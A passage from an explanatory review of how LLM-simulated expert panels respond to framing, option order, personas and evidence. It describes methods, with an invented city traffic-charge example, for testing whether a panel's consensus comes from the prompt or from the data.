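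The models' written explanations were more emphatic than their votes. Gürdal and Torul measured how closely each explanation resembled five sample justifications, one for each answer. On average, this method gave "strongly agree" 22.3% of the weight. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training for neutrality makes models avoid the strong label. This is plausible, but the method is probably not a reliable measure of what the models "really" think. The method also gave "strongly disagree" 13.9% of the weight, compared with 3.1% of the economists' votes, and it matched the economists' most common answer less often than the models' votes did.

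Agreement with the economists was weaker on propositions that divided them. The models seemed to do worse on recent questions, but most of that decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists. Some of the weakness is unavoidable. If 36% of economists agree and 34% are uncertain, the most common answer is close to arbitrary, and an excellent economist would often miss it. Still, people mostly convene policy panels on contested questions, and a model's record on settled questions is little help in judging how it will do on those.

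Gürdal and Torul also found that 13 of the 15 models sided more with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones, after allowing for the content of the questions. A panel of personas run on one of these models could share that lean. Every model received the same prompt, which Gürdal and Torul list as a limitation, so the study can't show how much these results depend on the prompt's wording.

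### Describing the same odds as a gain or a loss

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether framing changes the advice models give. They wrote 240 decisions about health, finance, careers and consumer rights, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. One version of the prompt gave the chance of success and another gave the matching chance of failure. Each call gave one of seven models a single version and asked for a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

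The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the 6,644 groups with complete answers, with rates ranging from 21.6% for a Qwen model to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer in only 7.1% of comparisons, so random variation explains little of the effect.

Only 0.63% of the groups switched between "yes" and "no", and 98.1% of the changes involved "uncertain". In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success but answered "no" when it read the chance of failure. For a policy panel, that change could mean rejecting a proposal instead of ordering a further study. These results don't show whether the uncertain answers would become "yes" or "no" if those were the only options.

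Stating both probabilities in the prompt is a simple remedy. In the follow-up, it reduced the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as for identical prompts. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the framing only reduced the rate to 22.8%. Consistent advice may still be bad, as Zhang and colleagues note, because most of the scenarios had no correct answer.

Simulated members of the public can react to framing far more strongly than real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) repeated an American experiment in which people read a news-style text on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending. Real participants' ratings of spending on the topic they had read about moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ratings by demographic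 personas moved by 0.64 with the model Qwen3.8 and 0.45 with Gemma 4.

The pattern across texts and spending areas was much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and human effects on Qwen3.8. A campaign could use such a panel to guess which message works best, but would greatly overestimate how many people it would persuade. Giving each persona stable values and its own disagreements with its party reduced the reaction on Qwen3.8 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still at least about four times the human effect.

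### Effects that appear only when the prompt names the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found almost no framing effect until Bose stated in the prompt what was being tested. The study used a classic problem about a disease outbreak, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Most people choose the certain option when the results are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The framing effect is the difference between the shares choosing the certain option under the two descriptions, and is about 0.50 in humans.

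When the prompt didn't mention psychology, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option almost every time under both descriptions, so the framing effect was only 0.02. When the prompt named the experiment, the effect rose to 0.62. It was larger still, at 0.79, for an invented problem that wasn't about disease, so the model wasn't just repeating the published figures. It may have learned how a framing experiment is supposed to turn out and answered to match. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and one pair of scenarios.

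These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results. In both experiments, wording alone rarely turned one definite choice into its opposite. Zhang and colleagues mostly observed movement into and out of "uncertain", an answer that Bose's two-option problem didn't allow. The gap between the options may matter too, since gpt-oss-120B strongly favored certainty.

When Bose named the experiment and gave the model a persona that was skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the framing effect reversed, to −0.32 on the disease problem and −0.46 on the invented one. On a mixed panel, this persona would look like an independent dissenter, even though one sentence in its prompt produced the dissent.

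Bose also tested *anchoring*, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number given in the question. The number had no effect when the model could already answer the question, but when the quantity was invented, the model's estimates followed the number almost completely, which is sensible when the question contains no other information. A policy panel could therefore easily end up recommending whatever draft figure it is given for something unfamiliar, such as the size of a new subsidy.

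### The order and labels of the options

The order of the options usually has a small average effect in recent tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models favored the option listed first by 2.1 percentage points on average. For 82.7% of item-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, which included both orders. But one model, GPT-5 mini, favored the first option in one answer format and the last in two others, by 13 to 23 points.

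A small average change can hide many individual changes that cancel out. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a fixed option order changed the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items switched between answering and declining when the order changed. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the model JEV on comparisons from political science. Reversing the order of a pair changed 8.8% of choices in one study and 8.5% in another, whereas repeating an identical request changed 1.4%. JEV favored the second position in one study and had almost no position preference in the other.

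A policy panel typically votes on one question, so a small average effect of option order across hundreds of questions gives little assurance about that vote. If the question is close, the order of the options may determine the verdict. Long lists add to this risk, because *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' selections moved toward the top of the list as the number of options grew.

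Researchers still disagree about the cause of this bias. According to a review in *GYROval* (2026), some attribute it more to the letters that label the options than to the options' positions, and removing the letters made GPT-3.5 much less biased. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the bias. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a small model answering under personas favored later options, and the researchers attributed this to the underlying model rather than the personas. Panelists simulated with the same model may therefore share the bias unless the analyst gives them the options in different orders.

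### The story around the task

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), which Bai and colleagues cite in their study of chair personas, reports that the narrative around a task explains several times more of a model's behavior than the assigned persona does. Wang and colleagues wrote three games with the same structure, in which the player investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. Three models played all three games under ten personas, such as "methodical" or "hands-on", in a total of 1,890 sessions.

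The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and tested most in the theft story. These habits were not good adaptations to the stories, since in the disease and theft stories the favored action was associated with less success on two of the three models. Replacing the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" didn't weaken the habits, so they came from the setting rather than the names.

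The ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers compared. Three very different settings will produce more variation than ten learning styles, and Wang and colleagues avoided role-based personas such as "cautious analyst". Within a single story, personas had large effects, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A policy panel normally takes place within a single story, so the ratio doesn't show that its personas are irrelevant. It does suggest that presenting ventilator allocation as a budget problem could change the debate more than replacing two of the panelists would, but this is a conjecture because the games had no policy votes.

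Wang and colleagues also found that the personas that kept their influence from one story to another were mostly those whose descriptions pointed to a specific action. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" talked more than average in every game. When the researchers described the same character in abstract terms, its consistency across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical behavior relative to the other personas.

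This may help explain why some roles change policy verdicts and others don't. The autocratic chair in the simulated hospital had instructions to rule quickly, which pointed directly to one of the options. But Bai and colleagues cite a study of simulated tumor boards in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions. A job title affects the words a panelist uses, but it may not favor any of the options.

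## How to detect a consensus fixed by the prompt

When roles change the panelists' language but not their votes, the agreement must come from something the panelists share. An analyst can identify it by changing one part of the prompt at a time and rerunning the panel.

In an invented example, a city wants to reduce traffic in its center. It gives 20 simulated transport experts a briefing with data showing that most congestion occurs during rush hour, and asks them to choose between no charge for drivers, a peak-hour charge and an all-day charge. Eighteen choose the peak-hour charge. After nine more runs of the panel, that option has 90% of the 200 votes. This agreement could come from the traffic data, the list of options, or the model's *prior opinion*, the answer it favors before it reads the briefing.

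### Removing and swapping the personas

The analyst starts with the no-persona baseline, which also drops any instruction to play a role. A program should check that the rest of the prompt is unchanged. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) did this when it removed the personality descriptions of simulated help-seekers, confirming that the remaining biographical details and task text were identical to the last character. The analyst then compares the winning option's share of the votes with and without the personas. The personas did not create the consensus if that share stays the same. If it changes, the personas affect the vote, though the new verdict may be better or worse.

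Averages over many questions can hide such changes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) removed the personas of more than 2,300 simulated Americans who answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey. With personas, 36.6% of Llama-2-13B's answers matched the real respondent's, compared with 37.0% without. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.8% and 39.1%. The match rate barely changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few. Both models are small, and each answer came from a single call, so chance may explain some of these changes.

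Next, the analyst replaces each expert with an irrelevant persona of similar length, such as a name and a favorite color. This shows whether an effect comes from the expertise or from having any persona at all. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in *Principled Personas* and found that irrelevant details could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. They measured the worst result among all the irrelevant personas, so a typical one does less harm. If irrelevant personas change a panel's verdict as much as experts do, expertise is a poor explanation for the change.

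### Rewording the question and changing the options

The analyst then restores the experts and rewords the question without changing any fact or option. The analyst also tries a version that reverses the framing, for instance by asking whether entry to the center should stay free. If the winning option's share changes more than it does between identical runs, the wording produced part of the agreement.

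Forecasts allow a stricter test, because the probabilities of related events must be consistent with each other. One rule in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If a panel gives a 70% chance that traffic will fall and, in a separate call, a 45% chance that it won't, the two forecasts add up to 115%. A candidate also can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasting systems commonly break such rules when they answer each question separately.

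The reversed question needs careful wording, because a phrase such as "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses more neutral pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

The analyst then changes the options while keeping the question and briefing fixed. Reordering the options should not change the votes. Removing an option that lost should not reduce the winner's votes, because a panelist who preferred the winner to every alternative still does. Adding an option may legitimately take votes from the winner if the new one is better. Adding one that is more extreme than the rest is useful because it shows whether votes shift toward the new middle of the range.

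### Withholding and reversing the evidence

The analyst can test the briefing by running the panel once without its data and once with data that point the other way, in the same format and at the same length, keeping everything else unchanged. For the city, the reversed data would be counts that show steady traffic all day. If the verdict weakens without the data and switches when they are reversed, the panel depended on them, much as the Delphi panels depended on the names of the AI agents. If the verdict stays the same, the briefing had little influence on it.

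Alur and colleagues ran a version of this test on 64 prediction-market questions that resolved within days of the forecasts. Their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. Its forecasts therefore depended on the search results.

A model can use evidence without weighing it well. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), fabricated news articles moved a model's forecasts sharply in the wrong direction, and its forecasts were also badly wrong when genuine coverage was misleading. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), adding recent news improved forecasts in some cases and worsened them in others.

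An unchanged verdict can also be reasonable. If the reversed figures contradict well-known facts, a sensible panelist will doubt them. If the withheld figures are famous, the model may have learned them in training. The test therefore works best with local or recent data that can't have been in the model's training data.

### Changing the model and repeating the runs

The analyst also gives the same prompts to a second model, preferably from another developer. A different verdict means that the consensus depended on one model's weights. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models share many errors and may react to a list of options in the same way. The analyst should therefore also test the second model with the prompt change that most affected the first model's verdict.

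Every version needs repeated runs, because chance differences between single runs look like effects of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each wording once and therefore treats its estimate of wording effects as an upper bound. Repeating the whole panel is best, because calls with the same persona often give the same answer.

Suppose the city's vote for the peak-hour charge has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or one vote in 20, between identical runs. The average of ten runs then has a standard error of 5/√10 ≈ 1.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the analyst should disregard differences smaller than about 4.5 points.

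### Reading the pattern of results

The table shows what to expect from each source of agreement. The last column gives the share of the city panel's votes that went to the peak-hour charge. That share was 90% with the original prompt.

| Change | Agreement from evidence | Agreement from the model's prior opinion | Agreement from framing or options | City panel (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
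| Remove the personas | Holds | Holds | Holds | 88% |
| Use irrelevant personas | Holds | Holds | Holds | 91% |
| Reword the question | Holds | Holds | May shift | 88% |
| Reverse the framing | Holds | Holds | Often shifts | 79% |
| Reorder the options | Holds | Holds | May shift | 87% |
| Remove a losing option | Holds | Holds | May collapse | 46% |
| Add a more extreme option | Holds, unless the new option is better | Holds, unless the new option is better | May move to the new middle | 52% |
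| Withhold the evidence | Weakens | Holds | Holds | 89% |
| Reverse the evidence | Switches | Holds | Holds | 87% |
| Change the model | Usually holds | May change | Often holds | 83% |

The agreement would have changed in the first two rows if the personas had produced it. In the city's panel, neither the personas nor the traffic data made a difference larger than chance. Reversing the framing had a moderate effect. But removing the all-day charge, which hardly anyone had chosen, cut support for the peak-hour charge from 90% to 46%, and the other 54% voted for no charge.

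The panel had mostly been choosing the middle option. Removing the all-day charge also cut the second model's support for the peak-hour charge, from 83% to 48%, so the agreement between the two models did not independently confirm the result. The city should report that its panel has no clear preference between a peak-hour charge and no charge. The charge may still be a good idea, but the vote provides no support for it.

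Suppose instead that support had stayed at 90% under every wording and every list of options. This stability would not show that the panel relied on the evidence, because a strong prior opinion could produce it just as well as strong evidence. Only the two evidence tests can distinguish these explanations. If the panel still votes for a peak-hour charge when traffic is steady all day, it is probably repeating the model's prior opinion. That opinion may be correct, since the model's training data probably include studies of real congestion charges, but the analyst should report it as one model's opinion, not as the judgment of 20 experts on the city's data.

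### Splitting the variation into shares

The tests above show whether the verdict moves. A further calculation shows how much of the variation in the answers comes from each source. The city's analyst asks the panelists to rate the peak-hour charge from 0 to 100, and runs every persona with every wording on every model, several times each. A statistical model then treats each rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall mean} + \text{persona} + \text{wording} + \text{model} + \text{run}$$

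Software estimates the variance of each term, and a term's share is its variance divided by the total. A full analysis also includes interactions, such as a role that matters only under one wording.

Suppose the variances are 12 for persona, 150 for wording (including the list of options), 48 for model and 90 for repeated runs, again with invented numbers and no interactions. The total is 300, so the shares are 4%, 50%, 16% and 30%.

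The same variances show how far to trust the panel's average rating. With *a* personas, *b* wordings, *c* models and *d* runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{persona}}}{a}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{b}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{abcd}$$

The original panel had 20 personas, one wording, one model and ten runs. Its variance is 0.6 + 150 + 48 + 0.45 ≈ 199, which gives a standard error of about 14 points. An analyst using only the spread of the 200 ratings would get a standard error of 0.7, because all the ratings share one wording and one model. Running each combination of five wordings and three models once takes 300 calls and reduces the true standard error to 6.8, while more runs of the original prompt would hardly reduce it.

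This simplifies the method that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets out for language models that rate or label text. In the paper's examples on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The shares vary greatly with the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on every model. The table shows the sources of variation in how original the ideas were and how many each answer contained.

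| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |

*Stable Personas* (2026) found a different pattern when it assigned models different levels of ADHD symptoms and had them fill out an ADHD questionnaire. The persona accounted for 92% of the variance, and the model and the wording for less than 1% each. This is unsurprising, because the questionnaire measured the trait that the persona specified. When the persona accounts for a large share of the variance, roles do change the answers, but the change may be excessive, like the over-determination in *Answering the persona, not the person*, and may be unrelated to accuracy.

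### Testing resolved forecasts against the baseline

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can test directly for added information. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, compared models of the American economy by regressing actual growth on two models' forecasts at the same time. For a simulated panel and its no-persona baseline, the regression is

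$$\text{outcome} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{baseline forecast}) + \gamma\,(\text{panel forecast}) + \text{error}$$

If γ is close to zero and β is not, the panel adds nothing to the baseline that this regression can detect. If γ is clearly positive, the panel's forecasts contain information that the baseline forecasts lack. For yes-or-no questions, the analyst can use a logistic regression on the log odds of the two forecasts. Leaving α, β and γ free lets the regression correct a baseline that stays too close to 50%, so the panel gets no credit for that correction.

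Fair and Shiller required that forecasts use no future information. For language models, this rules out questions that resolved before the end of their training data. The panel and the baseline also need the same access to human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may copy these from its training data or search results.

Alur and colleagues used a similar regression to compare their forecasting system with market prices, with nonnegative weights that summed to 1. On one set of questions, the system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. It still got a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the combined forecast scored 0.106. On another set, the system was more accurate than the market. The market's weight there was only 0.14, with an interval that reached zero, and combining the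 two slightly reduced accuracy. Knowing which forecast is more accurate is therefore not enough to tell whether the other one adds information.

Panels need one more control. The panel's forecast and the baseline's both contain random noise, so the panel can get some weight just for being another batch of calls. To allow for this, the analyst runs a second no-persona baseline and puts it in the panel's place. If the panel gets a weight of 0.35 and the second baseline gets 0.33 (invented numbers again), the roles have added almost nothing. The analyst should also test the fitted weights on newer questions.

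### Checks that are too easy to pass

Many studies validate a simulated panel by comparing its overall percentages with those of real people. Three studies from 2026 show how a panel can pass this and other common checks for the wrong reasons.

Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had 16 GPT-4.1 personas play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The game had either a 10% or a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and the prompt described this in one of two wordings, making four versions. The average first-round cooperation rate fell within a broad reference range of 0.36 to 0.63 in three versions and missed it by 0.011 in the fourth.

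The mix of personas probably explains much of this success. Half of the personas had mostly cooperative traits and cooperated 62% to 87% of the time, depending on the version. The other half cooperated 8% to 18% of the time. An analyst could have produced almost any average between those rates by changing the proportions of the two groups.

The panel provided far less information about whether players cooperate more when a game is likely to continue. The estimated increase was about 8 percentage points with either wording, but the 95% intervals ran from roughly −18 to +33 points. Wording had a much clearer effect. Without personas, rewording one sentence and moving it raised first-round cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40.

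A panel can also match published percentages less well than the same model does without simulating people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, simulated panels of up to 500 people, each described by four demographic traits, and had them tick every answer that applied. The main analysis used three surveys from the United States and Germany. Doudkin also asked each model directly what percentage of the population would tick each answer.

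The panels' percentages were off by an average of 12.39 points, compared with 6.27 for the direct estimates, which were more accurate in all nine comparisons. Counting each model separately, no persona in the panels ticked 66 of the 128 answers. With two of five models, for example, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22% of real respondents. Asking each persona for the probability of every answer reduced the average error to 5.34 points, after an adjustment for limits on the number of answers, but this was more accurate than the direct estimate in only four of the nine comparisons.

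Doudkin then tested two models on three demographic groups whose percentages had never been published. Repeating the national percentages gave a smaller average error (7.00 points) than the direct estimate (7.47) or the better panel method (7.65). A good match with national figures therefore doesn't show that the model simulates individuals or groups well. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, so a bias toward these unfavorable findings is unlikely.

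Another common check is whether a persona behaves as described. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, looked for side effects on choices that the persona should not influence. For instance, they switched a simulated user between high and low risk tolerance and asked which color of phone case the user would choose. They ran the main test on 477 artificial decision settings and five open-weight models. They counted a shift when the probabilities of the two choices changed by more than 15 percentage points.

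The choice shifted in at most 3.6% of the settings when the prompt gave the user a definite color preference, but in 37.7% to 76.3% of them, depending on the model, when the prompt said that the user had no preference. A separate set of 160 questions gave similar results, with shifts on 51% to 81% of them. The models mostly answered correctly that the user had no color preference when Ren and colleagues asked them to state it.

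These side effects can distort the result an experimenter cares about. Ren and colleagues gave models 60 investment choices between two funds whose brochures had different colors, and told them that the colors were random. Replacing a cautious investor with a risk-seeking one raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, and by 69.5 when it was muted. Three of the five models account for nearly all of this average gap of 25.5 points.

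In the city's panel, a "cautious" engineer might vote differently from a "bold" one even when caution is irrelevant, and the analyst could mistake the difference for expert disagreement. To check for this, the analyst can ask the panelists a few questions whose answers should not depend on their roles, such as which of two equally good logos to print on the road signs.

### A quality check without a large survey

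An easier check is to look for contradictions among the simulated answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour designed one for opinion surveys in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (AAAI, 2026). They asked models to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person, rating on a six-point scale how harmful various claims are to specific groups.

If simulated men rate a claim 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. A weak test requires the average person's rating to fall between the men's and the women's for most claims. A strong test requires one fixed mix, such as half men and half women, to explain the average person's ratings on all claims about a topic. Neumann and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 passed the weak test with the threshold set at 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong test.

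Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. If a model attributes practically the same opinion to men, women and the average person, the order of the three ratings is random, and the average person's rating falls in the middle only about a third of the time. The model then fails the weak test because it doesn't distinguish between the groups, not because it attributes contradictory opinions to them.

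The check also compares the answers with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree about statements such as "A circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4 correctly showed no gap on the obvious statements, but its gap on abortion was only 0.07 points. One version of GPT-3.5 had a gap of 3.42 points on abortion, but it also had a gap of 0.45 points on the obvious statements. Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims corrected its group differences but made its answers less consistent.

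The test is easy to apply to expert panels. The city's analyst could ask for the average rating among the panel's economists, among its engineers, and among both together. If the combined rating falls outside the range between the other two by more than chance allows, the panel's average doesn't describe any possible mix of its members. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since consistent ratings can still be wrong.

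### Cost, multiple comparisons and unresolved questions

The city's tests require 2,400 calls, 200 each for the original panel, the ten changed versions in the table and one extra version on the second model. Lorenz and Fritz paid about 11 dollars to run their ransomware panel once, so running twelve versions of a study like theirs ten times each would cost roughly 1,300 dollars. Writing versions that change only one thing probably takes more effort than running them.

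A small pilot can show which factors are worth paying to vary. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three AI judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeated runs cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the design with one prompt and one judge.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one looks significant when nothing has changed. One of Nakajima's personas seemed to respond to incentives, since its cooperation rose from 33% to 75% when the game was more likely to continue. But this was the most striking result among 32 combinations of persona and wording, with only six games in each condition. Two ways of correcting for the number of combinations gave p-values of 0.043 and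 0.059, and the strictest method could not have given a p-value below 0.075 whatever the data. Nakajima now treats the result as something to replicate.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) stresses that analysts have many choices to make in such simulations. An analyst who tries enough prompt wordings will eventually find one that breaks a consensus or one that preserves it. Analysts should therefore decide before the first run which comparisons count, how large a change matters and how many runs to make.

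The hardest limit to overcome is that some questions never resolve. For example, no later event will show whether the city should have charged drivers. The city can ask the panel for forecasts about other cities that are introducing charges, such as whether traffic will fall by a tenth within a year, and compare these with the baseline's forecasts. It would need many such forecasts to learn much about the panel's accuracy.
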